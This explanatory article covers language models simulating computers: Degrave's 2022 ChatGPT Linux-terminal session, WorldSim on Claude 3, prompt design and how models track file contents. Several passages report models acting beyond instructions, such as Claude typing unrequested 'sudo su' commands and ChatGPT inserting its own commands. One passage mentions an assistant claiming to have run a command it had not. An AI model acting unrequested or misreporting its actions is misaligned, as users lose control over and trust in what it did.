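# Imagined computers: ChatGPT as a Linux terminal, WorldSim and WebSim

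## The ChatGPT terminal of December 2022

An imagined computer has no machine behind it. The user types a command, and a language model writes what a real computer might have printed. The idea reached a wide public in the first days of December 2022, when Jonas Degrave, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, got ChatGPT to act as a machine running Linux, an operating system common on servers. Degrave described the session on the blog Engraved and credited the idea to Frederic Besse, who had told him that day that he had done the same. ChatGPT was then less than a week old. Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News* reproduces a tweet from 5 December in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the service had launched the previous Wednesday and had just passed a million users.

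### The session

Users can control a Linux machine entirely by typing commands in a terminal, a window that runs a program called a shell. The shell reads each command and carries it out. For example, `pwd` prints the name of the directory (folder) the user is working in, and `ls` lists the files in a directory.

Degrave began with a prompt in plain English: "I want you to act as a Linux terminal." He would type commands, and ChatGPT should reply only with what the terminal would show, inside a single code block. He told it not to write explanations and not to type commands unless he asked. He would use curly brackets for anything he wanted to say in ordinary English. His first command was `pwd`.

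According to the answer, he was in the root directory, the top level of the file system. He listed the home directory, where a user's files are normally kept, and found it nearly empty. He then asked for a file of jokes, and when he displayed the file, it contained jokes.

Degrave then wrote and ran a short Python program and got the right result. He went on to one that finds the first ten prime numbers by a compact but very inefficient method, and ChatGPT gave the right ten. The program took 30 seconds on his own machine, while ChatGPT answered in about 10, which led him to remark that for some purposes the new machine was already faster than his laptop. ChatGPT could answer faster because it was not running the program, and the first ten primes make a short line of text however laborious the method. Degrave called what he had found a virtual machine, but that term normally means a computer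 that software emulates inside another computer, and such a machine does execute its users' programs.

Degrave then tried Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs and runs it in isolation. He had the package print "Hello from Docker", and the greeting appeared. He checked for a graphics processor and found none. A check for a network connection succeeded, so he looked up the latest release of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The reply was version 1.12.1, released on 5 August 2022.

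Degrave found that number remarkable because he understood ChatGPT's training data to end in September 2021. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) offers a simpler account, in which the number dates from the summer when the model was trained. However, OpenAI (2022) wrote when it launched ChatGPT that the underlying series of models had finished training early in 2022. Perhaps some later text was in the training data, or perhaps the model continued a familiar run of version numbers and happened to produce a real one, but a single reply is not enough to tell which.

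Degrave explored this network with Lynx, a browser that displays web pages as plain text, and eventually requested the address of ChatGPT itself. The page that came back described a large language model named Assistant, ready to receive messages. He sent it a question about artificial intelligence, formatted like data sent between programs, and got a correct explanation. Finally, he asked Assistant to act as a Linux terminal, and it complied. He now had a terminal inside a chatbot, on a website he had reached from a terminal inside ChatGPT. The same model wrote every layer, and none of the pages came from the actual web.

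### What ChatGPT was doing

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It adds each new piece to the text, then predicts the one after it. In a conversation, the model reads the transcript so far before it writes each response. Degrave's transcript included both his commands and the model's earlier replies.

*ChatGPT Clone*, a worked example in the documentation of LangChain, a library for building software on language models, shows this mechanism. It replays Degrave's session on another OpenAI model and prints the full text sent to the model at each turn. The text contains a general description of an assistant, the recent exchanges and the new command. There is no disk or list of running programs, so the response to the second command can reflect the first only because the first is still in the text.

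Every model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the reply. The LangChain example has a much tighter limit because its code passes only the last two exchanges to the model. In the printed record, the instruction to act as a Linux terminal has dropped out by the fourth message, but the replies still look like a terminal's because the remaining exchanges do. A few commands later, the jokes have dropped out too. If the user had asked to see the file then, the model would have had to make up new jokes or report that the file was missing.

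ChatGPT was a chat model, a language model further trained to answer as an assistant. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. OpenAI made ChatGPT by starting from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and training it on conversations in which human trainers had written both the user's and the assistant's parts. The trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and adjusted ChatGPT by trial and error towards replies with high scores. OpenAI listed wordiness as a side effect, which its trainers had encouraged by preferring longer answers. Degrave's ban on explanations makes sense given this tendency, since a terminal shouldn't comment on its own output.

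None of this training gave ChatGPT any tools, so it could not store a file, run Python or contact a website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced ChatGPT's first web browser and first working Python interpreter in March 2023. OpenAI wrote there that the only thing a language model can do out of the box is "emit text", and that a separate process has to carry out any instructions in that text.

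Assistants in 2026 usually have such a process. In January 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that ChatGPT could run commands directly in Bash, a widely used Linux shell, inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a real machine. Anthropic had given its assistant Claude a similar ability the previous September. By July 2026, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes, ChatGPT Work ran in the cloud, and its desktop version could also use files and applications on the user's computer, with permission. A user who types `ls` to such an assistant may well get a list of files that exist.

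The two cases can look identical on the screen, so Willison recommends opening the log of what ChatGPT did. The assistant might say in its main reply that it had run a command when it had not, but it cannot forge the log. Programs in the real container could not make their own network requests, except to fetch software packages through an intermediary that OpenAI controls, so in this respect the container was more confined than Degrave's imaginary one.

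### Consistent and faithful

An imagined computer can be judged by two standards. A response is consistent if it agrees with what the session has already shown, and faithful if it matches what a real computer would have printed.

In the Docker step of the LangChain replay, the model's response is consistent with the session but not faithful to how a real computer behaves. The user's command creates a one-line script that is supposed to print the greeting, but the line has a quotation mark before "Hello" and none after "Docker". A real shell would reach the end of the script without finding the closing mark and report an error. The model instead printed "Hello from Docker", which contradicts nothing earlier in the session and is plainly what the user wanted to see.

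A subtler case comes a little later in the same replay, when the user runs `ping`, a command that sends small packets of data to another computer and times the replies. The model lists three replies from the BBC's site, each after exactly 14.945 milliseconds, and a summary that correctly gives their average as 14.945 and their spread as zero. On a real network, three packets would hardly ever take the same time to the thousandth of a millisecond.

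Faithfulness is a clear standard only where the earlier session or the outside world fixes the answer. The prime-number program has one correct output, and the query for the latest PyTorch release has one correct answer at any given moment. Degrave's terminal gave 1.12.1 and the LangChain replay gave 1.8.1, which cannot both have been the latest release. The two also differed on whether the machine had a graphics processor. Degrave's had none, while the replay produced an Nvidia card with a driver version and a temperature. Neither answer is wrong in itself, because some real computers have such a card and others don't. But the imagined computer should stay consistent, so a machine without a card should not acquire one ten commands later.

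### How people received it

The session spread within days. David Weinberger wrote about it on 4 December in *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), struck by the idea of storing a file in a file system that had not existed until someone asked for it. He also complained about the post's casual anthropomorphizing, with some reason, since Degrave wrote of ChatGPT's "imagination" and asked whether it was aware of its own existence. The next day, Willison (2022) recommended the post for its "surprisingly realistic results", while describing the nested chatbot's replies as hallucinations.

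On 5 December, Fatih Kadir Akın started *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, a public collection of instructions for ChatGPT, with the Linux terminal prompt as its first entry (Akın, 2022). The collection had about 124,000 stars, the marks of approval that GitHub users give to projects, as of May 2025 (Ecosyste.ms, *awesome-chatgpt-prompts*). Many people will have come across the imagined terminal there, as a prompt to paste in, without having seen Degrave's account of the session.

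Technology sites covered the story as an entertaining illusion. Hackaday praised Degrave's exploration, wondered how soon someone would make the terminal run a fake cryptocurrency miner as a joke, and asked readers not to fall for the hype. At TechRadar, Maddison suggested in *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine* that the training data had probably included Linux manuals and records of real shell sessions. He also reported that another user had ChatGPT simulate a bulletin board system, a service that home computer owners dialled into by telephone before the web. That session went from simulated modem sounds to a chatroom, where an invented visitor called Lisa was waiting to talk. Nobody could check Lisa against a real computer's output, so the simulation only had to be plausible and consistent.

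Other readers did not believe what they saw. One wrote on a discussion forum that the interaction seemed nearly impossible unless ChatGPT had access to a real Linux machine or Degrave had picked his results very selectively. People who had tried it replied that the effect was real but the output was unreliable. One could not get the supposed internet connection to work at all.

The worry about selection was fair. Degrave's post presents a single session, chosen because it was worth showing, and gives no count of failed attempts. Looney, in *My Dinner with ChatGPT*, described how a writer could easily mislead readers, even unintentionally, by trying a dozen prompts, refreshing each a handful of times, and publishing the best of some sixty results. Looney thought the problem was especially bad with ChatGPT because each reply depends on the earlier conversation, which readers of an excerpt do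 not see. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch announcement that rewording a prompt slightly, or trying the same prompt again, could change the answer. Even the LangChain page appears to join two runs. It shows `/home/user` as the reply to the first command, but the transcript sent to the model on the next turn has `/` there.

So the post is good evidence that ChatGPT could sustain a session of this length and variety, but it doesn't show how often it would. In the replay, another model given nearly the same commands also produced the right primes, a working network and a chatbot on OpenAI's site, which makes it unlikely that Degrave had simply been lucky. The two sessions differed on the graphics processor and the PyTorch version, which the transcript had left the model free to invent.

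People kept building imagined computers after tools arrived. In 2024 WorldSim gave users an imagined command line for building worlds, and WebSim gave them an imagined browser whose pages a language model wrote on request. By 2026 researchers were training models specifically to simulate terminals and comparing their output with that of real ones. *Can LLMs Be Computers*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes work by the company Percepta that turns a language model's internal machinery into an interpreter, so that the model carries out a program's instructions instead of guessing the result.

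## How a prompt turns a chat model into a terminal

Degrave's prompt was seven sentences of ordinary English. He needed only terminal output from a model that OpenAI had trained to hold conversations, so most of the sentences address some way that conversation might get into the output.

### The 2022 prompt, clause by clause

The prompt "I want you to act as a Linux terminal" gives ChatGPT a role. White, Fu and colleagues call such a role a persona in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023). A persona lets users ask for a kind of output without knowing the details. Degrave did not have to describe the layout of a directory listing or the wording of an error message, because the role implies both.

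When the role is an object or an animal, White and colleagues suggest that the user also explain how input reaches it. In their example, the user's text is what an owner says to a dog, and the reply is the sounds the dog makes. Degrave does this in his second sentence, where he explains that he will type commands and ChatGPT will reply with what the terminal should show. Without that sentence, ChatGPT might treat the message `ls` as a question about what the command does.

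The phrase "what the terminal should show" is inexact. A real terminal window shows the shell prompt (a short string, often ending in `$`, that means the shell is ready), then the command the user typed, then whatever the command printed. Degrave's third sentence narrows this to "the terminal output", but doesn't settle whether the shell prompt belongs in the reply. Researchers who train models to stand in for terminals have to decide whether to include it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model trained to predict how computers and other environments respond to actions, includes both the command's printed output and the shell prompt that follows it.

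The same sentence restricts the reply to a single code block, the box in which ChatGPT displays code. The box keeps columns aligned. It probably also makes the model more likely to produce terminal output without commentary, since web pages about Linux tend to put commands and their output inside such boxes and commentary outside them. Degrave then ruled out commentary twice more, with "and nothing else" and "Do not write explanations".

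The instruction "Do not type commands unless I instruct you to do so" is meant to stop the model from writing the user's next command itself. A model that continues a record of a terminal session may do this because such records contain the user's commands as well as the machine's output.

The curly brackets let Degrave speak from outside the fiction. A real shell would treat an English sentence as a faulty command, so a faithful imitation would return an error. White and colleagues describe the general technique as creating a small language, in which the model should take one thing the user writes to mean another. They recommend an unambiguous notation. Degrave's isn't quite unambiguous, because Bash uses curly brackets to group commands, but in practice a bracketed English sentence is hard to mistake for code. In LangChain's replay of his session, the bracketed request for a file of jokes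 leads the model to type four commands, this time on instruction. One creates the file and the other three each add a joke.

The last sentence of the prompt gives the first command, `pwd`, so ChatGPT's first reply is a directory path, which stays in the transcript as an example for later replies. If Degrave had sent only the rules, ChatGPT might well have answered that it was ready to begin, and that remark would have been the first example instead.

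### Terminal text and assistant training

The prompt can be this short because the model was trained on a lot of terminal text. Manuals, tutorials and help threads contain many commands followed by their output, so a line reading `pwd` usually comes before a path. In *LLMHoney*, Pranjay Malhotra (2025) tested 13 models as the shell of a honeypot, a decoy computer that security researchers set up for attackers to break into. He gave the models instructions but no extra training, and attributed their performance to what they had learned about system commands in earlier training. Once a session is under way, the transcript looks like a terminal log, and each reply in the right format makes another one more likely.

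Chat training makes it harder for ChatGPT to imitate a terminal, because OpenAI's trainers encouraged wordy answers. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher interviewed in Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), argued that the chatbot format made ChatGPT successful but also made it very hard to turn the system into anything else.

However, the chat training that makes ChatGPT inclined to explain also makes it obey Degrave's instruction not to. A base model might add an eighth sentence to his seven instead of obeying them. Chat training also teaches a model to stop at the end of its turn and wait for the user. A terminal log has no such stopping point, because the next command follows the output of the last one.

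AI companies now also train models to operate real terminals, but this need not make them better at imitating one. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *ECHO*. In the usual method, the model writes commands, a real machine runs them, and the model reads the output. The training adjusts only how the model writes commands, not how it predicts the output. This training hardly changed how well models predicted the terminal's output in sessions recorded from a stronger model. When the researchers added output prediction to the training, a 14-billion-parameter model's prediction error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on one set of tasks.

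### WorldSim's prompt

Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research took a different approach in March 2024 with WorldSim, which ran on Claude 3, a chat model made by Anthropic. *Claude worldsim (sysprompt)* (eggsyntax, 2024) preserves the text, which begins with a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It reads "Assistant is in a CLI mood today" (CLI is short for command-line interface) and adds that the human "is interfacing with the simulator directly". In the looser lines that follow, capital letters, punctuation and meaning are optional, but "hyperstition", a word for fictions that make themselves come true, is necessary.

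Malhotra explained these choices in a demonstration that Latent Space recorded. He took the third person from Anthropic. Anthropic's Amanda Askell had published Claude 3's system prompt, which opens with "The assistant is Claude", as The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* shows. Malhotra read this wording as an acknowledgement that the assistant is one of many characters the model could produce. A simpler explanation for why his version worked is that it resembled the instructions Claude normally received. Anthropic has kept the style, and its *System prompts* gives the same opening for the later Claude Haiku 4.5. Malhotra's only explanation for using the word "mood" was that he had found it oddly effective.

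Malhotra's prompt contains no prohibitions like those in Degrave's. Instead, it shows the model a format to continue, as one would with a base model. He wrapped each command in `cmd` tags because he believed Claude had been trained heavily on tagged text. The tags separate what someone typed from what the machine printed. A second pair, `ooc`, is for asides and is named after the role-players' abbreviation for "out of character".

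Malhotra also published a finished session with the prompt. Anyone who used this version sent Claude five commands and five replies as though the conversation had already taken place, and Claude continued from there. Since the model has only the transcript to go on, a pasted session can have the same effect as a real one. Malhotra said he shared it because he wanted everyone to have the same set of commands. Friends who had made their own versions got quite different worlds.

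### The opening session

The session begins in the Documents folder of a user called `simulator`, on a machine called `anthropic`. The user types `cd ..`, which moves up one level. The reply shows a new shell prompt with the right location, then continues with an `ls` that the user had not typed, a list of four ordinary folders, and an `ls -a`, which also shows hidden files (those whose names begin with a dot).

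After the second `cd ..`, the reply lists a single home folder, `simulator`, which matches the user's name. It then moves up to the root directory without a command to do so and lists that as well. No directory sits above root, so a real shell would stay there after the third `cd ..`. The simulated shell also stays there and gives the same listing as before.

Claude's reply then includes the command `sudo su`, which requests full control of the machine. A password prompt appears, followed by an `ooc` aside that reads "you enter the secret admin password". The shell prompt now ends in `#`, as it does for an administrator, and another `ls -a` lists a folder called `.hidden_truths`. Malhotra told his audience that he had not asked Claude to do any of this. He said Claude did it because it could predict him pretty well, and he did want to see something.

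He ignored the folder. Guessing that the machine had a directory of companies, he typed `cd sys/companies`. Claude replied with a listing of folders for six technology companies, then entered the Anthropic one and opened a hidden folder called `.classified`. Malhotra joked that Claude must be interested in Anthropic, but the company's name had appeared in every shell prompt so far, which made its folder an easy choice. Inside `.classified` were `constitution.txt`, `god_mode.py` and `world_sim.exe`.

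The user's last command is `run world_sim.exe`. The reply shows startup messages, then a Big Bang and a welcome to the "Anthropic World Simulator". The same reply contains a `help` command, followed by a menu of seven commands for creating, changing and questioning simulated things. It also contains the commands that switch consciousness on and create a universe.

### Unix, or a story about a computer

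A model that continues this session could be drawing on manuals and logs that record how Unix behaves. It could also be drawing on the web's many stories, from films, games and novels, in which someone breaks into a computer and finds a secret folder.

For a while, the replies fit both kinds of text. `.hidden_truths` is a legal folder name, and a real machine would have listed it in response to `ls -a`, with or without the administrator's password. A reader of thrillers would say that the password revealed it. This reply therefore doesn't show which kind of text the model was continuing.

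The command `cd sys/companies` works in the session but would fail on a real Linux machine, where `/sys` contains information about the hardware and the core of the operating system. `run world_sim.exe` should fail too, because an ordinary Linux shell has no `run` command and `.exe` is the ending for Windows programs. Someone told Malhotra on Twitter that he should have run a file ending in `.sh`, the usual ending for a shell script. He replied that he was a prompt engineer and that it was working. The objection was right about Unix, but in both cases the session follows the story, and in a story a hero who finds a file called `world_sim.exe` will be able to run it.

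The prompt encouraged this by describing a simulator and a terminal that lets truths speak. Another example of the same setup is *worldsim*, a program published by tmc (2024). Its `ls` lists files and its `cat` displays one, as in Unix, but the text of the displayed file follows the story. The file is a README, which normally describes what a folder contains. Here it contains a welcome to a "reality simulator" and a statement in capitals that consciousness is primary and the self an illusion.

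That division is often harmless, because Unix does not determine what people keep in their files. White and colleagues asked ChatGPT to act as the terminal of a computer that an attacker had compromised, and the imaginary files contained signs of a break-in, as files on a real compromised machine might. The conflict arises only when Unix determines the output, especially when it requires an error. Something similar happened with Degrave's much plainer prompt, when LangChain's terminal printed the Docker greeting despite a missing quotation mark, although the model may just have overlooked the mark.

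WorldSim's opening is not a fair sample of what Claude 3 would usually do, because Malhotra had an interface for saving conversations he liked and chose to publish this one. Claude invented the `.classified` folder once, in Malhotra's conversation, and everyone else's session then began with text that already included it.

### How the frame fails

A reply can be formatted exactly like terminal output and still be wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots that use language models, lists format errors separately from unbelievable answers and from answers that contradict the session's history. Most of the failures below involve formatting or confusion about who is speaking.

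The mildest is the echoed command, where the model repeats what the user has just typed. Nearly every reply in LangChain's replay begins this way, with the command after a `$`. In WorldSim's session, the first two replies leave the command out and the last two repeat it. Real logs contain the commands as well as the output, so the model is copying the user's part of the log when it should produce only the computer's.

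The model makes a more serious error when it writes the user's side of the session. When LangChain's user typed `cd ~`, which on a real machine changes directory and prints nothing, the model added a `pwd` of its own and answered it, although the prompt forbade this. *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (2023) contains a session from ChatGPT itself, started with almost exactly Degrave's prompt. In that session, commands that should have printed nothing, such as saving a line of text to a file or deleting a folder, got the reply `/home/user/Documents`. This also contradicted the first `pwd`, which had given `/home/user`, because no command had changed the directory since.

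Both models failed when the correct output was empty. Chat training probably includes very few empty replies, and the sessions had opened with a path, so a path was a natural substitute. WorldSim avoids the problem because its replies include the shell prompt, which gives the model something correct to write even when a command prints nothing. The definition in *Qwen-AgentWorld* has the same effect.

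Malhotra found the extra commands fun, but they are a defect for anyone who wants to control the machine, because they add actions to the transcript that the user never took. The model will then write later replies as if those actions had happened.

A chat model can also start behaving like an assistant again while it is still simulating a terminal. White and colleagues mention that ChatGPT, asked to act as a MySQL database, may ask the user to describe the table being queried, whereas a real database would return rows or an error. Pranjay Malhotra tested 13 models and found that the weaker ones tended to make obvious mistakes or add unnatural text, although none stopped acting as a shell altogether.

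Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have made this problem worse. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a honeypot in which ordinary software answers the familiar commands and passes the rest to a language model. Some of the output contained lines such as "The user wants to...", which immediately give the decoy away. Qwen 3.6 produced such lines on almost every command. Gemma 4 produced acceptable output about 97% of the time when tested alone but only about 57% inside the honeypot, partly because its reasoning leaked and partly because the commands it received there were harder. After the designers suppressed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 100% on a set of 13 commands. Their remedies included fixed answers for a few commands and a filter that deletes telltale lines, so the last figure measures the whole system rather than Gemma's own ability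 to stay in character.

Step-by-step reasoning helps a model stay believable, as long as the user doesn't see it. *SoK* reports an experiment by Guan and colleagues in which models asked to work step by step sustained much longer sessions before giving an unbelievable reply.

The model stops acting as a terminal altogether when it refuses. Karan Malhotra mentioned getting replies like "sorry, I can't do that". A real terminal may print a standard "permission denied" message, but a first-person apology comes from the assistant. If the apology stays in the transcript, the model has an example of the assistant speaking to continue from.

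### Did WorldSim reach the simulator?

Malhotra believed that his prompt changed more than the format. He described the assistant as an entity that chat training repeatedly summons, and the simulator as the underlying model, which can continue any kind of text. He said that with some coaxing, the assistant would "take a back seat" and the user could interact with the simulator directly, though he qualified this as "what I like to consider directly".

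The opening session partly supports him. An assistant normally answers and waits, but Claude kept typing new commands, as a base model continuing a log might. It did this in its first reply, when the session had no earlier replies to copy.

The session can also be read as a chat model playing a terminal, and Malhotra himself pointed out that Claude 3 was still a chat model. His system prompt describes the assistant as being in a certain mood, which is close to giving it a role. The refusals suggest that its training as an assistant still affected its behavior. The unrequested commands fit this reading too, because an assistant eager to please might act on what the user seems to want before being asked, and Malhotra's own explanation was that Claude had guessed his intentions. The `ooc` aside, which reads like a player stepping out of a role, is weaker evidence because Claude may only have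 been copying one in Malhotra's opening text. A better test would be to give a base model the same opening lines and see whether it also looks for the secret folder.

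## How files persist without a disk

A well-written prompt gets replies that look like a terminal's. Keeping files consistent is harder, because a user who saves some text expects to find it unchanged twenty commands later, and the transcript is the only place an imagined computer can store it.

### Machine state and transcript

A real computer has a machine state *s*. A command *a* changes it to a new state *s′* = T(*s*, *a*), where T stands for the rules of the operating system. The computer also prints some output, but this usually shows only a small part of the state. `ls` lists files without showing their contents, and `cat` displays only the files that the user names. `rm` deletes a file and normally prints nothing.

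The next command acts on the state *s′*, regardless of how the machine reached it. `ls` would still list the right files even if someone erased every record of the earlier commands.

A language model has a record of the commands but not the computer's state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's task with a formula equivalent to ô ~ p(o | d, h, a). The model predicts an output ô from a description *d* of the environment, the history *h* of commands and outputs, and the new command *a*. The state *s* isn't among the inputs, so the model has to work out the relevant part of it from the history for each response. If one of its earlier replies was wrong, the model later treats it as though a real computer had printed it.

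When ChatGPT plays a Linux terminal, it can reread the session, but it has no separate record of the files as they stand after the commands. One early reader compared it to a friend who plays the part of a computer and doesn't take notes, which is right about the missing record but overlooks the transcript.

### Copying and deduction

On 4 December 2022, the statistician Radford Neal tried ChatGPT as a terminal and posted the whole session on a discussion forum. Early on, he saved "hi there" in a file named `/tmp/x`. When he entered `cat /tmp/x` to display the file, ChatGPT printed "hi there".

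ChatGPT did not need anything like a disk for this, because the words were in Neal's command, beside the file's name. Language models such as ChatGPT can retrieve such words through attention, a mechanism that lets the model use the earlier parts of the text most relevant to the next word. A model has many attention heads that work in parallel and respond to different features of the text.

Researchers have found attention heads that perform this kind of lookup. Given "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and then "Box F contains the", a model should continue with "apple". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that attend to the object in the right box and copy it into the answer, while other heads supply its position. If a file name works like a box label, the same lookup can fetch the file's text.

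Copying earlier text from the transcript can fail when a command has changed a file without printing anything. In an example from Long and colleagues, a user deletes `report.txt` and many turns later types `cat report.txt`. The correct reply is an error message, but the text of the report may still be in the transcript, next to its name, so a model that only copied it would print a file that no longer exists. The model also has to find the `rm` command and let it override the earlier text.

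The command `mv`, which moves or renames a file, requires a longer deduction. After `mv old.txt new.txt`, the file's text still appears next to the name `old.txt` in the transcript. To display `new.txt`, the model has to trace the new name back to the old one and then find the text.

### Neal's session

Neal's session tests all of this, along with arithmetic and loops. The table lists the main file commands in order, with the output a real machine would produce.

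| Command | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| `cat /tmp/x /tmp/y` | hi there, 5+7 | hi there, 5+7, three times over |
| Run the program in `w.c` | veeeeely | go veeeeely |
| `ls` in `/tmp` | a.out, flub, glik, w.c, x, xaa, xbb, xcc, y, z.c | The same list without x and y |
| `flub/z`, after `mv flub/* xbb` | No such file or directory | No such file or directory |
| `xbb/z` | go go | go go |
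| `cat a b c d`, sorted | A, H, T, X | A, H, T, X |
| `cat a a c b d d` | A, A, T, X, H, H | AA, CT, B, HD, HD |
| `cat a a c b d d`, sorted | A, A, H, H, T, X | AA, B, CT, HD, HD |
| `cat a b c d`, sorted | A, H, T, X | A, H, T, X |
| `cat a b b c c d`, sorted | A, H, T, T, X, X | A, B, B, C, C, D |

The most impressive result involved moving a file. Neal had compiled two small programs named `z`, one in the directory `flub` that printed "go go" and one in `glik` that printed "Ho Ho". He then typed `mv flub/* xbb`, where the asterisk stands for every file in `flub`. ChatGPT correctly printed only a new shell prompt. When Neal tried to run `flub/z`, the file was gone, and `xbb/z` printed "go go". The name `xbb/z` had not appeared in the transcript before, and the `mv` command had not mentioned `z`, so ChatGPT could not have got the answer by copying from the last line that named the file.

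The listing of `/tmp`, which came shortly before the move, correctly includes three directories whose names had to be deduced. A loop had just created them by adding "x" to "aa", "bb" and "cc". The missing files, `x` and `y`, were the oldest. About a thousand words separate them from the listing, nearly half of them in a calendar for 1926, so the files were probably still in the context window.

ChatGPT had displayed both files correctly when Neal asked for them by name. With `cat x`, attention can match the filename to earlier text. To answer `ls`, which names no file, the model has to collect every creation, move and deletion in the directory.

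The program in `w.c` went wrong in a different way. Neal had written four versions of a source file, `z.c`. The first would print "ho ho", the next two "go go" and the last "Ho Ho". He copied the first 15 characters of `z.c`, everything up to the opening quotation mark, into `w.c` and then added a new ending with the word "veeeeely", so the program should have printed only that word.

ChatGPT included three extra characters, "go" and a space. If miscounting had been its only error, the output would have been "Ho veeeeely", because `z.c` now contained "Ho Ho". It seems to have used an older version of the file, which a real disk would no longer have had. When Neal displayed `w.c`, the text matched the faulty output, except that the code for a new line had become an actual line break, which would have stopped the program from compiling.

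For the last group of commands, Neal saved the letters A, X, T and H in files named `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. The strange output of `cat a a c b d d` looks like a blend of file names and contents. "CT" combines the name `c` with its content T, and "HD" combines H with the name `d`. The commands that created the files put each name next to its content, as in `echo T >c`, so ChatGPT may have found the right places in the transcript but mixed up the names and contents.

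Neal then asked for the same output in alphabetical order, and ChatGPT correctly sorted its earlier wrong answer. The result was consistent with the previous reply but didn't match what any real machine would output.

The next command produced the right letters again. Neal had given exactly the same command three steps earlier and got the right answer, so ChatGPT could get it right by repeating that answer, without having kept track of the files. When he tried a new combination, it printed the files' names in capitals instead of their contents.

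Repetition also explains what happened to the directory, because ChatGPT could copy an earlier listing, including any mistakes in it. Later in the session, Neal asked for a detailed listing of `/tmp`. It contained the same eight names as before, and `x`, `y`, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` were still missing. He saved a new file, `xx`, and listed the directory again. This listing included `xx`, but `z.c` had disappeared.

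This is a single session, and Neal did not repeat his commands to see how often each error came up. The errors are still informative because most have an identifiable source in the transcript. Even the tripled output in the first row can be traced to Neal's previous `cat` command, which had asked for the same file three times.

### Files nobody has opened

Some files have a name in the transcript but no contents. In WorldSim's published session, Claude listed `constitution.txt` in a hidden folder, but nobody opened it. A real disk would already hold the file's contents, whereas Claude would write them only when a user displayed the file, so two users who continue from the same published session may read different constitutions.

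*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the same effect in the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object at the start. If the player gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers. When the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had settled on one beforehand.

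A file can be tested the same way, by regenerating the reply to `cat`. The text should be the same each time if it is already in the transcript, but it can change if only the file's name is there.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard method for reasoning about a partly visible state to computer programs. An observer assigns a probability to every state the program might be in. When the program prints an output, the observer rules out the states that don't fit it and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, suppose a program holds a list (a, b) and swaps the two items half the time, without showing whether it has done so. The observer gives each order a probability of one half. If the program then prints a as the first item, the probability of the order (a, b) rises to one.

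In that example, the program has already swapped the items or left them alone, and the output reveals which. An unopened file on an imagined computer has no settled contents yet. The model's reply to `cat` rules out other possible contents in the same way, but it also determines what the file contains.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a chatbot relying only on the public conversation can't guarantee answers consistent with a secret word unless it reveals the word there. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, but the next guess calls for a different answer for each. The chatbot reads the same conversation whichever word is the secret, so its probability of giving any particular answer is the same in both cases. It therefore can't guarantee the right answer for both words.

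Researchers tested whether chatbots could keep a secret word by splitting a game of hangman into several branches. In one branch, the chatbot had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. Standard chatbots of all sizes failed to confirm the word they had revealed and reject the rest. Reasoning models could choose a word in their hidden working, but chat services discard that working between turns. Chatbots passed when the researchers gave them a private memory that lasted between turns.

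The proof still allows a single session to be consistent. If a model gave every answer with exactly the probability that the earlier answers imply, nobody could tell its sessions from those of a machine that had picked the file's contents at random beforehand. Someone could detect the difference only by returning to an earlier point in a session and continuing differently.

Actual models fall short of that ideal, and some commands make it practically impossible to reach. `sha256sum` computes a 64-character fingerprint of a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different fingerprint. If a user asks for the fingerprint of an unopened file, the model can easily make up a plausible one. But when the user then opens the file, the model has to invent text that matches the fingerprint, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. A user could discover the mismatch by computing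 the text's fingerprint on a real computer.

Designers can settle some facts in advance by writing them into the prompt. One training prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* specifies the version of Linux and only 2 GB of free disk space. It also specifies that after a download fails, the package manager's list of stored files should still show the partly downloaded file.

### How well models keep track

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) studies the same problem in a simpler world than a file system, a set of seven boxes. A text lists what each box contains, then describes up to 12 operations that add objects, remove them or move them to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Its answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

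They designed the task after finding a flaw in an earlier experiment, in which a small program had read the contents of beakers from a language model's internal activity with about 75% accuracy. In 87.6% of those cases, the beaker had not changed or ended up empty, so the answer required little or no tracking. In the remaining cases, accuracy was 3.1%. The same caution applies to imagined terminals. Most files in a session never change after the user creates them, so a long run of correct answers may show only that the model copies well.

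On the box task, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents. In the main comparison, only `text-davinci-003`, from the same GPT-3.5 series as the model behind ChatGPT, succeeded. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the full contents correctly more than 25% of the time. Kim and Schuster also tried an instruction to move everything from one box to another without naming the items, much like Neal's `mv flub/* xbb`. Accuracy fell quickly towards the level of guessing as the number of operations grew. ChatGPT's success with Neal's command fits these results, since the directory contained one file and he moved it once.

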